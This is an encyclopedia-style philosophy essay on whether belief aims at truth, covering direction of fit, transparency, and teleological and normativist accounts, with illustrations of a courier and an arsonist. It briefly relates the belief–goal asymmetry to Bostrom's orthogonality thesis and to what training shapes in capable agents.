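# Truth as the aim of belief, and the asymmetry between beliefs and goals

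## Beliefs, goals and the claim that they differ

Philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by two kinds of mental state: beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which set what the agent tries to bring about. Many of them hold that belief "aims at truth", so that a false belief has failed as a belief. Philosophers have no comparable agreed view about desires, or about the goals that an agent pursues for their own sake. Philosophers of mind and epistemologists have discussed this contrast for half a century. It now also appears in arguments about advanced AI, where many people expect a more capable system to have a more accurate picture of the world but leave open what the system will want.

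The *asymmetry claim* is that beliefs are subject to a standard or pressure that fixes their content, and final goals are not. Suppose a courier who wants to deliver medicine and an arsonist who wants to start fires share a perfect map of a city, which stands for their beliefs. If the map had one street in the wrong place, both would lose their way there and both would need to make the same correction. But checking every street on the map against the city would not show either goal to be an error.

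A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else. One thing can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Suppose an arsonist heads for Mill Street because he believes there is a timber yard there, but the yard is in Canal Street. He was mistaken to have the goal of reaching Mill Street, and he will drop it when he learns where the yard is, but he will still want a fire.

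### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard picture of the difference in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases do not match the man's list, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (Anscombe, quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

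Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief should change to fit the world; with a desire, it is the world that should change. The courier carries one document of each sort, a map and a delivery list. When the map disagrees with the streets she redraws the map. When the list disagrees with what is on the doorsteps she gets back in the van. (The labels are a trap for anyone reading further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives belief a "mind-to-world" direction of fit, while Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, calls the very same direction "world-to-mind".)

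The picture is hard to turn into a definition. In 1994, Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when things look to its holder as if p were false, while a desire that p tends to survive and to move its holder to make p true. Sobel and Copp give counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but still believes, without any doubt, that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her football team to win, but stops wanting this once it starts losing.

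A dilemma underlies the counterexamples. If whatever displaces the old belief is itself a belief, Smith has used the notion he set out to explain. If it is only an appearance, the person can dismiss it as misleading and keep the old belief. Sobel and Copp think anyone who replaces "tends to" with "ought to" will face much the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a consensus.

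So direction of fit is better as a picture than as a theory. It is also too broad to capture what is special about belief because, as Engel points out, thinking and imagining have the same direction of fit. An arsonist who supposes, for the sake of planning, that the fire station is empty has represented the city as being a certain way. If the station is full, he is mistaken only if he also believes it is empty.

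### What "belief aims at truth" means

Bernard Williams coined the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" in *Deciding to believe*, a 1970 essay that he reprinted in a 1973 collection. He wrote about plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining or that the substance in front of one is salt, and set religious and moral conviction aside. He meant three things by the phrase: people assess beliefs as true or false, to believe that p is to believe that p is true, and to say "I believe that p" is, in a qualified way, to claim that p is true.

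A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), takes the first item on this list to mean only that beliefs can be true or false, and objects that the first two items are then equally true of imagining and supposing. The third seems more like a result of belief's aiming at truth than an account of what that aim is.

Later philosophers used Williams's words to make a stronger claim, that a single feature distinguishes belief from other attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this feature by comparing belief with imagining. If I believe that snow is black, something is wrong with my belief, but I can imagine the same thing without any fault in my imagining. Knowledge is tied to truth more tightly than belief is, since nobody can know a falsehood. Belief falls between imagining and knowledge because a belief can be false, but is faulty if it is.

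The word "aim" is at least partly a metaphor. Engel remarks that beliefs do not contain "little archers", and people sometimes prefer a comforting belief to a true one. The main theories of belief replace the metaphor with different things: a goal that the believer or the believer's cognitive system really has, a norm that applies to beliefs, or a function that belief-forming mechanisms acquired through selection.

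Many who say that belief aims at truth agree that this aim is *constitutive*. A constitutive aim is one that a state or activity must have to be the kind of thing it is. For example, concealing something involves the goal that somebody not find it, so someone who accidentally drops a key under a doormat has not concealed it, however well hidden it is. Those who think a norm governs belief prefer to compare it with chess. The rules are part of what chess is, so people could not play chess without them. Sliding a bishop along a rank still counts as a move, though an illegal one, whereas knocking it over with a sleeve does not.

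In both comparisons, failure is possible, since people find concealed keys and beginners make illegal moves. Similarly, a map with half its streets wrong is still a map, and it is wrong by the standard for maps. A drawing of streets for a board game is not an inaccurate map of the city, because it was never meant to show the city accurately. If truth is the constitutive aim of belief, then every false belief is a failure, but nothing follows about how many of an agent's beliefs are false.

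Why think belief has such an aim? Mostly because of what the aim would explain.

The first evidence usually given that beliefs differ from goals is that people cannot believe at will. If the courier is offered a fortune to believe that Mill Street is north of the river when she can see that it is south, she can say it is north, or hire a hypnotist, but she cannot simply believe it. Williams thought that, unlike the inability to blush at will, this was not just a quirk of human psychology. He argued that if I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know that I could. It is then unclear how I could regard the result as a belief, as something that purports to represent reality. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. One reply in *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* is that a person might still be able to choose what to believe when the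 evidence does not settle the matter. The argument also separates beliefs from goals less than it first seems to, because a bribe will not make the arsonist want to deliver medicine for its own sake either.

A better example of the difference between beliefs and goals is the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it." This is absurd to say, although it could easily be true of someone who has not looked out of the window. One explanation is that the speaker commits herself to the truth of the claim about rain and also disowns that commitment. Desire produces no such absurdity, since "I want the warehouse to burn, and it isn't burning" is an ordinary complaint.

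When an agent considers whether to believe that a bridge is open, only evidence about whether it *is* open seems to count, which philosophers call transparency. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, describes a larger hope, that an aim of truth would explain how beliefs are assessed. We assess beliefs both as correct or incorrect and as rational or irrational, and a belief can be rational but false, or irrational but true. If every believer aimed at truth, a correct belief would be one that achieved this aim, and the rules of evidence would be instructions for achieving it. Believers would then have the same reason to follow those rules that anyone has to follow good advice about reaching a goal they hold. Owens doubts that belief has an aim in the sense this explanation needs. Others think the aim is unnecessary even for distinguishing belief from other attitudes, because to believe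 something is just to hold it true, or to have a state that guides action in the right way.

### The orthogonality thesis and three readings of the asymmetry

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the goal half of the contrast in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He claims only that the combinations are logically possible, and he allows for weak constraints. For instance, a very simple system might not have the memory to hold a very complex goal.

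The courier and the arsonist could therefore both be brilliant. But this depends partly on how Bostrom defines intelligence. An agent cannot predict well if its beliefs are inaccurate, so a very intelligent agent in his sense already has fairly accurate beliefs, at least about whatever it predicts well. The definition places no constraint on what the agent wants.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents Bostrom's thesis as one premise in the case that powerful AI could be catastrophic. The thesis remains in dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be right about organisms, but it concerns how existing minds came about, while Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible.

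The asymmetry claim is broader than the orthogonality thesis because it concerns beliefs as well as goals. People who assert the claim may mean quite different things by it.

On the *constitutive reading*, the claim is about what beliefs and goals are. A belief that puts Mill Street in the wrong place is defective as a belief, but the wish to start fires is not defective as a wish.

On the *rational reading*, the claim is about what reason requires. Both agents ought to give up the false belief once they have seen the street sign, but no evidence or argument could rationally require either of them to give up a final goal.

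On the *training reading*, the claim is about what training produces. Any training process that produces capable agents will tend to correct their beliefs, whichever goal they have, but will not determine what that goal is.

The constitutive reading could be true even if the rational reading is false. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, and if the arsonist's goal is irrational too, the rational reading is false. But a goal can be irrational without failing as a goal. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* draws a parallel: many people think that rational preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), but nobody concludes that desire *aims* at transitivity. The orthogonality thesis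 would also be unaffected, because Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's man is irrational and needs only that he could be intelligent. Bostrom says the same about an agent that is blind to objective moral facts, if there are any.

The rational reading could also hold without the constitutive one. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* describes a gravely ill patient who comes to believe that she will recover, partly because she thinks the belief will help her to. The paper argues that this is a real belief that does not aim at truth. Evidence still limits what she may rationally believe; she may not believe that she has already recovered. But this limit does not make truth the aim of her belief, just as someone who takes a walk within the law is not walking in order to obey it. The patient's state may not quite be a belief. If it is, belief as such has no constitutive aim at truth,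 and reason may still require both agents to correct their beliefs about the street while requiring nothing of their goals concerning medicine or fires.

The training reading is the most independent, because it would hold even if belief had no constitutive aim and reason favoured no belief or goal over another. Suppose an employer tries out thousands of drivers and keeps those who reach the addresses they set out for, without asking what they do on arrival. Wrong streets hinder couriers and arsonists alike, so the drivers who remain will have good maps but could have any goals.

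Suppose the employer instead keeps only drivers who deliver medicine when nobody is watching, and never sends anyone across the river. She is now selecting for goals, and the map can stay wrong about streets on the far bank for years. These are still errors, and a driver with good evidence about the far bank ought to correct them, but her training does nothing to bring that about. Even a proof that belief constitutively aims at truth would give her no reason to trust that side of the map.

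## Believing as an attitude with truth as its goal

Suppose the courier's dispatcher tells her by radio that the north bridge is shut. She wonders whether to believe him, and soon she is wondering whether the bridge is shut. This is an example of transparency. According to Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, the question whether to believe that p gives way to the question whether p, and answering the second settles the first. In their own example, a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. A listener naturally thinks "Should I believe that?", and then starts thinking about Iraq.

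Assuming and imagining differ from believing, though all three involve regarding a proposition as true, which Shah and Velleman call *acceptance*. A courier who knows that the bridge is open can still ask whether to assume, for planning, that it is shut, and no fact about the bridge will settle that question. She will adopt the assumption if it helps her plan and drop it when it stops helping.

Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, adds that the courier moves directly from the question of whether to believe the bridge is shut to the question of whether it is shut. If truth were an optional goal, she would need a further premise, perhaps that it is good to have true beliefs about bridges, to get from the bridge's being shut to believing that it is, but she needs none. Shah thinks this is part of what deliberating about belief is, and would hold for any deliberator, human or not. Sullivan-Bissett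 (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, specifies that regarding p as true is both necessary and sufficient for a deliberator to believe p. Once the courier has concluded that the bridge is shut, she has no further decision to make about whether to believe it.

Transparency also helps to explain how people can deliberate about belief even though nobody can believe at will. Shah and Velleman point out that people can affirm things arbitrarily, as when they tell themselves a story or try out a hypothesis. Affirming that p counts as a judgment, the kind of mental act that normally produces a belief, only if the person does it in order to answer correctly whether p is true. So people can deliberate about whether to believe that p, but only by considering whether p is true.

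All this concerns what deliberators take themselves to be doing. Vanity and fear still affect what people believe, even while they weigh evidence. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, imagines someone who sees a crucifix-shaped pattern on a piece of toast and comes to believe in God. The toast is not evidence, but he takes it to be, and transparency requires only that. He could not knowingly and directly adopt the belief for the comfort it would bring.

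Richard Moran has written about a different kind of transparency, which concerns how people know their own minds. If someone asks the courier whether she believes that the bridge is shut, she will usually consider the bridge rather than search her memory for a belief. Shah and Velleman find this question ambiguous. If it is about what she already believed, she can ask herself whether the bridge is shut and notice what she is inclined to say, but she must not start reasoning, because reasoning might change the belief she is trying to detect. If it is about what she believes now, reasoning is the right method, though it can still fail. A nervous passenger may conclude by reasoning that his plane is safe and then find that he still believes it will crash, so his conclusion about the plane does not tell him what he believes.

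Deliberating about whether to believe p may not exclude every question except whether p is true. Steglich-Petersen reports that he can easily ask himself whether a belief would be unpleasant or would help his self-esteem. He could even convince himself that he would be better off believing in life after death, but he cannot go directly from that conclusion to the belief. Conor McHugh likewise thinks it too strong to say that practical considerations cannot even occur to a deliberator. Sullivan-Bissett agrees and adopts a weaker claim, *exclusivity*, that such considerations may come to mind but cannot move the deliberator to believe. This claim is about reasons, not causes. As McHugh says in *The Illusion of Exclusivity*, nobody denies that the benefit of thinking oneself popular can help to cause the belief that one is. McHugh rejects exclusivity as well, and Miriam McCormick also denies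 that deliberation about belief is transparent.

### Acceptance with an aim

The *teleological account* of belief takes the word "aim" literally. David Velleman gave its best-known version in a 2000 essay. He began with the problem that behaviour does not seem to distinguish belief from other kinds of acceptance. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout, collects his examples. A child pretending to be an elephant wants a drink, so she moves her arm, as her trunk, towards a chair that stands for a pail of water. A man hanging in a metal cage high above the ground knows that the cage is secure, but he imagines himself falling and clings to the bars. Both act in a way that would get them what they want if what they imagine were true, which is also how beliefs lead people to act.

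Velleman therefore distinguished belief from other kinds of acceptance by its aim. To believe that p, in his view, is to accept p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The child accepts that the chair is a pail, but she has no such aim, so the falsehood doesn't spoil her game. Velleman rejected knowledge as the aim of belief because a true belief is correct even if someone reached it by bad reasoning, and he rejected usefulness because a false belief is incorrect even if it is useful.

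A belief can aim at truth in two ways. Sometimes a person intends to accept p only if it is true, and this intention governs whether she accepts it. Far more often she has no such intention, as when the courier sees that the road is wet and believes it without having set out to discover anything. Velleman attributed the aim in these cases to cognitive systems that natural selection or training has designed to make their owner accept only truths. Philosophers sum up his account by saying that belief is acceptance *regulated for truth*, meaning that an intention or a cognitive system helps determine when the person acquires, revises and drops it.

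The regulation of belief for truth need not be complete. People may have evolved to see predators that are not there, or learned to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman still counts the results as beliefs because they respond to evidence, however imperfectly. A man who thinks that everyone at work likes him will probably reconsider if his coworkers keep leaving him to eat lunch alone.

The definition has trouble with some ordinary cases. The handout describes a history teacher who tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student aims to imagine only what is true, but imagining something does not by itself make her believe it. One could reply that forming mental pictures is not a way of accepting anything. Behaviour may also distinguish belief from imagining better than Velleman allowed. Adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run away.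 Velleman answered that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. But if belief and imagining motivate people in the same way, it is unclear why the belief should have the stronger effect.

Sullivan-Bissett proposes to identify beliefs by what they do across all contexts, including those outside games. The child who reaches for the chair with her pretend trunk will go to the tap when she is really thirsty. If this proposal works, philosophers can say what belief is without mentioning truth as an aim. They would then need the aim only if it explained something else, and the obvious candidate is transparency.

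Steglich-Petersen defends a teleological account based on deliberation. In his view, anyone who asks whether to believe that p necessarily aims to believe p only if it is true. States formed without deliberation count as beliefs derivatively, because truth-regulated mechanisms replace the intention. Sullivan-Bissett's *Aims and Exclusivity* quotes him as calling these mechanisms a "subintentional surrogate". If deliberators have this aim, transparency seems easy to explain, since only considerations that bear on whether p is true could show them whether believing p would achieve it. The account would also change the asymmetry between beliefs and goals, because beliefs would be subject to a standard of truth on account of a goal, though one that every believer must have.

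### Guessing, believing and the exclusivity objection

Owens objects that if belief had such an aim, believers would behave more like guessers. By his definition, an attitude towards p aims at truth if whoever takes it does so with the purpose of taking it only if p is true. Guessing fits this definition. A man who knows roughly how tall he is cannot guess that he is exactly seven feet tall, even for a million dollars. He can say the words, but guessing requires trying to be right, and he knows that this answer won't achieve that. Similarly, a footballer could not shoot at the goal by deliberately putting the ball in the stands, even if someone offered to pay her.

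If the man is in a quiz where he wins a million for correctly saying whether the world's population is above seven billion, he should guess even if he has no idea, since he wins nothing by staying silent. He should guess even if he has to give the figure to within ten million and will almost certainly be wrong. In a timed quiz with several questions and a series of clues for each, he might do better to wait until the clues favour one answer, though not for so long that he misses the next question. Each time, he balances the aim of being right against the other things he wants, and this balance determines how much evidence he needs before guessing. But the prize does not make it reasonable for him to *believe* that the population is above seven billion, and thinking about the money will not make him believe it.

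The contrast between guessing and believing is narrower than it looks, because the seven-foot case shows that a reward for one particular answer cannot sway a guesser either. But a guesser can use the stakes to decide when the evidence is good enough, and a believer apparently cannot.

Owens thinks we can't distinguish believers from guessers by saying that believers care more about truth. No sane person would care more about avoiding a false belief on world population than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million dollars, yet a rational person with no evidence will still form no belief about it. Nor can believers care only about avoiding error, because they could do that by believing nothing. A teleologist might say that only intellectual goals count, such as avoiding error and having opinions on a wide range of subjects. But then the rules of evidence would leave out most of what people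 care about, and the aim of truth would not explain why anyone should obey them, as it was supposed to.

Owens grants that, from the outside, a believer resembles a collector of Penny Blacks, a Victorian postage stamp. The collector does not want fakes, but she cannot keep checking each stamp forever. Practical matters, such as how important a subject is, also affect how much evidence a reasonable believer needs. But the collector can tell herself that she has checked for long enough and then buy the stamp, while a believer cannot form a belief by telling herself that she has looked at the evidence for long enough.

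Sullivan-Bissett illustrates the objection with a philosopher who has a paper to finish and a lot of evidence that her partner is unfaithful. She would like to have a true belief about this, but for now she cares much more about staying calm enough to write. If truth were one of her aims in the ordinary sense, she could put it aside until the paper was done, just as she might run three kilometres instead of five to get back to her desk. But once she has concluded from the evidence that he is unfaithful, she believes it, whatever her deadline. (Thomas Kelly makes the related point that people who do not care what the truth is still believe it when they see the evidence.) Sullivan-Bissett infers that the teleologist loses either way, because the supposed aim is not an aim if nothing can outweigh it, and if something can, then truth is not all that settles what to believe, and transparency fails.

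Steglich-Petersen replied in 2009 that people do weigh the aim, but at a different moment. Engel describes his cases in *Belief and the Right Kind of Reason* (2013). Someone puts off forming an opinion about global warming because it would take too much study. A schoolteacher stops looking for the pupil who broke a window because she would have to scold the pupil if she found out who it was. Engel agrees that people make such decisions, but he thinks they make them before they begin to form a belief. Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof make the same criticism in *A defence of Owens' Exclusivity Objection to beliefs having aims* (2013). By their reasoning, the teacher has not yet adopted the aim of truth about the window, so she cannot be weighing it against anything. Steglich-Petersen rejects the criticism in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, and Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof maintain it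 in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*.

The critics dismiss the weighing too quickly, since people often weigh aims they have not yet adopted, for instance when they wonder whether to train for a marathon. But Steglich-Petersen's cases do not answer Owens, who excluded decisions about inquiry from the start. A person may stop reading about O. J. Simpson's guilt because she is bored, but we learn nothing from this about what it is to believe that he is guilty. Suppose that a pupil now confesses convincingly to breaking the window. The teacher will believe him, although she had weighed the aim of finding out and decided that she would rather not know.

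McHugh instead denies exclusivity. According to *Aims and Exclusivity*, he replaces it with a weaker condition he calls "demandingness", which allows a deliberator to weigh truth against other things. Sullivan-Bissett replies that practical considerations only change the standard of evidence for believing something in a particular context, and that the deliberator does not treat them as reasons for the belief.

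This answer concedes a good deal, because the million dollars only changes the quiz contestant's standard of evidence. It gives him no reason to prefer one number to another. The remaining dispute is whether believers can change the standard knowingly, as guessers do. Shah and Velleman describe a case in which they apparently can. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234 can treat the total as a hypothesis until she has checked it, or she can decide that she has checked enough and let it stand as a belief. The harm an error would do and the effort of further checking can properly influence her decision. Similarly, a person may have practical reason to believe, and not merely suspect, that there is a predator in the shadows, and to suspect, but not yet believe, that he has proved a famous conjecture. These decisions are very like the stamp collector's decision to stop checking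 and buy.

Shah and Velleman insist that the person is only choosing how to classify something she already accepts. She cannot decide that the total is 3 because she likes the number 3, and she can only pretend to reopen a question whose answer is obvious. So a reply like McHugh's works only when the evidence is good but could be better. It does not help in the case of the unfaithful partner if the evidence is overwhelming, since the philosopher would then have to pretend to be in doubt.

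A teleologist could also accept that nothing outweighs the aim of belief and still call it an aim. Sullivan-Bissett thinks this would take a lot of explaining, because people can weigh every other aim against others, even staying alive, which someone might give up to save a person she loves. The teleologist's explanation of why believers ought to respect evidence would also be weaker. It treats the rules of evidence as advice about reaching a goal, and such advice matters less to people who care less about the goal. But evidence about a partner's fidelity does not lose its force when the believer would rather not know. Owens suspects that saying belief aims at truth only restates the claim that a belief must be true to be correct.

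### The teleologist's dilemma

Velleman thought that truth is usually the aim of a cognitive system inside the believer. If so, we wouldn't expect her to weigh that aim against her other aims, just as nobody weighs the aims of her visual system against her career plans. The philosopher's inability to put off believing would then be no objection to the claim that belief aims at truth. But Shah has a separate argument, known as the *teleologist's dilemma*, against relying on such systems.

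The argument depends on how closely an acceptance must be tied to truth to count as a belief. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), another handout from the Harvard course, distinguishes a weak reading from a strong one. On the weak reading, truth-tracking systems share control with other influences, such as wishes. A father who thinks his son innocent partly because he cannot bear the alternative then has a real belief, as he surely does. But this reading makes it hard to see why a deliberator should ignore her wishes altogether, since she could weigh her peace of mind along with the evidence and still expect to end up with a belief. On the strong reading, truth-tracking systems have sole control. This makes it clearer why only evidence should matter to her, but it implies that the father does not believe his son innocent and is merely in a state that looks just like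 belief.

Shah doubts that even sole control would explain transparency. On that explanation, a deliberator would have to reason that she wants to form a belief about the matter, that her reasoning will not produce one unless she attends to the evidence, and that she should therefore attend to it. People do not go through these steps; the courier, for example, just starts thinking about the bridge.

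The dilemma helped persuade Velleman to stop deriving the standard for belief from its aim. He and Shah now explain transparency by a norm of truth that they think is part of the concept of belief, while Sullivan-Bissett explains it by the biological function of the mechanisms that produce beliefs. Other philosophers have kept the teleological account and tried to answer the dilemma.

Toribio (2013), in *Is There an ‘Ought’ in Belief?*, argues that on the strong reading the father can still have a belief. A heart that pumps badly is still a heart, and a mechanism whose function is to represent only the truth may likewise go wrong under the pressure of a wish and produce a defective belief. But this treats every influence of wishes or interests as a malfunction. Steglich-Petersen says there is growing evidence that evolution has equipped people to form beliefs partly through processes that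 do not track truth. If natural selection favoured people who think too well of themselves, their belief-forming mechanisms are not malfunctioning when they do so.

The weak reading is easier to defend. Transparency describes deliberation as the deliberator experiences it, so Toribio explains it by the act of deliberating rather than the resulting state. Deliberation about whether to believe that p ends in a judgment. To judge is to try to do something, and nobody can try to do something while thinking she is doing it defectively. The deliberator must therefore see herself as responding only to the truth, even when a wish is influencing her. Steglich-Petersen gave a similar reply in 2006, arguing that truth may in fact regulate beliefs only weakly, even though deliberators are, as far as they know, guided by truth alone.

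The handout suggests that there would be no good reason to have one rule for deliberation and another for every other way of forming beliefs. This would be a fair complaint if the difference were simply part of the definition of belief, but Toribio explains the difference as a consequence of what judging is.

By 2013, Steglich-Petersen thought that his earlier reply had assumed too much. It implied that merely understanding what belief is makes it impossible to let anything but evidence guide one's deliberation. Yet philosophers, who presumably understand what belief is, still argue about whether anything else is relevant. He now starts from the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that doing it will not further that aim. Suppose a man says that he rolls over twice in bed every morning for his health, but adds that he knows it will do his health no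 good. We would doubt either that health was his aim or that he knew it wouldn't help. Anyone trying to settle whether p is true aims to get the answer right, so she cannot settle it on grounds that she knows to be irrelevant to the answer.

This covers people who ask whether p is true, but transparency is about people who ask whether to *believe* that p. Steglich-Petersen suggests that when transparency holds, these are the same question in different words. When Bob finds sun in one forecast for the Costa Brava and cloud in another, and exclaims, "Now I wonder what to believe!", he is wondering about the weather. But if he asks himself whether it might be a good idea to believe in an afterlife, despite having no evidence for one, he is asking about belief. That question does not immediately lead him to ask whether there is an afterlife, and he may never settle it by looking for evidence.

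This reply to the dilemma holds up best. It allows wishful beliefs to be beliefs, and it does not require deliberators to go through Shah's extra steps. It also makes the case of the unfaithful partner less puzzling. The philosopher's deadline gives her no reason to conclude that her partner is faithful, because she knows that it has no bearing on whether he is. She also cannot normally conclude that he is unfaithful and then decline to believe it, since, as Steglich-Petersen notes, there is a good sense in which deciding that p is true just is forming a belief about p. The nervous passenger judges that his plane is safe and still believes it will crash, but he did not choose to believe this.

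However, the reply succeeds by assigning the aim to the activity of settling a question, which people can take up or refuse for practical reasons, as the schoolteacher did. The principle behind it also applies beyond belief. An arsonist who is looking for the fastest route to the timber yard cannot knowingly pick a street because it has a pretty name. Steglich-Petersen himself concludes that philosophers no longer need an aim of belief to explain transparency, so teleologists are free to look for a weaker one. Shah and Velleman accept that toddlers and animals have beliefs without ever asking what to believe. The only aim left for these beliefs, and for most of an adult's, is whatever regulation the believer's cognitive systems provide, and this has to be loose enough to allow wishful thinking.

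## Belief as subject to a norm of truth

A father who believes his son is innocent because he cannot bear the alternative has a real belief, and if the son is guilty, the belief is incorrect. Loose regulation for truth does not explain this, since it allowed the father's wish to determine what he believed. Shah and Velleman argue that how an attitude is regulated does not settle how it ought to turn out. They conclude that a separate *correctness standard* applies to beliefs: a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true.

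"Correct" has to mean more than "true" here, or the standard would be trivial. Fassio (2011) quotes Ralph Wedgwood, who says that someone in a correct mental state has got things "right". Fassio himself compares correctness in belief to correctness in playing a song. A musician plays a song correctly only if the notes come in a certain order, so the performance ought to follow that order.

The *normativist account* makes the norm of truth part of what belief is, as the rules of chess are part of chess. On this view, a belief can fail to meet the norm but must be subject to it. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, rejects normativism and finds it more appealing to compare belief with boiling, a state that a liquid is in because of physical facts alone. Norms could still apply to beliefs without being part of what beliefs are, much as safety rules apply to boiling water.

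### Deliberation, essence and content

Shah bases his argument for the norm on transparency, the fact that the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p is true. When the courier asks herself whether to believe that the bridge is shut, she uses the concept of belief. If that concept includes the correctness standard, she already accepts that the belief would be correct only if the bridge were shut. So she looks for evidence about the bridge and ignores everything else. The standard doesn't apply when she asks whether to *assume* that the bridge is shut.

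This leaves room for wishful thinking, because the standard influences only people who are using the concept of belief. The father has never asked himself what to believe about his son, so he never had to apply the standard, and his wish affected how he took in the evidence. Shah and Velleman can therefore accept that beliefs are only weakly regulated for truth and still explain why deliberation is so strict. The teleologist's dilemma was meant to show that an account based on regulation alone could not do both. In their combined view, a belief is an acceptance that is regulated for truth, at least weakly, and that is correct if and only if it is true.

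Wedgwood argued for the norm in 2002 without relying on deliberation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that whether a belief is correct depends entirely on whether it is true, so necessarily all true beliefs are correct and all false ones incorrect. He then concludes that since this is a necessary feature of beliefs, it belongs to their essence.

Critics have attacked both steps. The dependence of correctness on truth may show only that if one belief is correct because it is true, every other true belief is correct too, which leaves open whether any belief is correct for that reason. This objection matters little to an opponent who already accepts the correctness standard. The objection to the second step is more serious, because a feature can be necessary without being essential. Socrates, for example, is necessarily the only member of the set that contains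 just Socrates, but belonging to a set is no part of what it is to be Socrates. Wedgwood's opponents can therefore grant that false beliefs are always incorrect but deny that this is what makes them beliefs.

Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, starts from what it takes to understand a statement about someone's beliefs. One can understand the statement that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest without any notion of what people ought to do. But to understand the statement that Ebenezer *believes* Mallory reached the summit, one has to see that Ebenezer ought to believe this only if Mallory did. This "ought" is objective, so it applies even if all Ebenezer's evidence is misleading, and it does not depend on what he wants. Assertion differs in this respect, since a person can decide to assert what she knows is false and still succeed in asserting it.

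Boghossian then asks whether the norm comes from belief or from its *content*, the proposition believed. Saul Kripke and others had claimed that content itself is normative, so that describing what someone is thinking already implies something about how they ought to think. But the same content can occur in a desire. If Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next president, his desire will be satisfied if Gore wins and frustrated if he loses, and neither outcome makes the desire correct or incorrect. If there are objective facts about what is desirable, a desire could fail to match them. Boghossian points out that the standard would then come from those facts, rather than from the mere fact that Ebenezer has a desire with a certain content.

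So Boghossian argues that content is normative only if people can understand it solely through its role in belief. He gives some reason to think that they understand desire this way. We can imagine a creature with beliefs and no desires much more easily than one with desires and no beliefs, because to want something is to want things to be different from how one believes they are, or at least to be unsure how they are. On this view, a man who says he lives in Aarhus because he wants to is expressing satisfaction with an earlier choice. But merely entertaining a thought does not obviously depend on belief, and Boghossian leaves the question about content open.

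The asymmetry between beliefs and goals does not depend on whether understanding a desire requires understanding the standard for belief. Even if nobody could understand what an arsonist wants without understanding that standard, his wanting a fire would not be incorrect. Boghossian's comparison of belief with desire is normativism's most direct support for the constitutive reading of the asymmetry claim.

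### Whether anyone can follow the norm

The philosophers Glüer and Wikforss object that a norm of truth could not guide anyone. To follow the rule "believe that the bridge is shut only if it is shut", the courier would first have to settle whether the bridge is shut. She would then already have a belief about it, so the rule could not help her form one.

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts the point but thinks it shows only that the guidance must be indirect. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs has reason to follow other rules, such as believing what informants say only if they are experts. The courier can find out whether her dispatcher has seen the bridge without first settling whether it is shut. Boghossian similarly compares the norm of truth to the advice to buy low and sell high. Investors cannot apply this advice directly either, but it explains why they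 should follow rules they can apply.

Shah and Velleman reply instead that a deliberator who turns straight from the question of what to believe to the question of what is true is thereby being guided by the norm. This reply works only if the norm explains why she does so, and Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief* that it does not. Nobody ought to hold every correct belief, including one about the number of blades of grass on each private lawn in London. Shah and Velleman therefore say that the norm forbids incorrect beliefs and merely *permits* correct ones. If the courier concludes that the bridge is shut, the norm forbids her to believe that it is open but only permits her to believe that it is shut. She could comply with the norm and still decline to form that belief because it would be painful or disloyal, whereas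 transparency implies that she has nothing left to decide.

A normativist could answer that the courier is trying to reach a belief one way or the other, and only one option is permissible. But then her aim is part of the explanation. The handout *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* suggests another answer. Exactly one of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment is correct at any time, so suspending judgment would also be ruled out. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that people can suspend judgment for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, someone might think it morally corrupt to have any opinions about Middle East politics.

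That example does not quite fit, because a person who has already concluded that the bridge is shut can hardly then suspend judgment about it. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof are willing to grant this. They say that if people cannot conclude that p without believing it, this fact explains why nothing is left to decide, and the permission adds nothing to the explanation.

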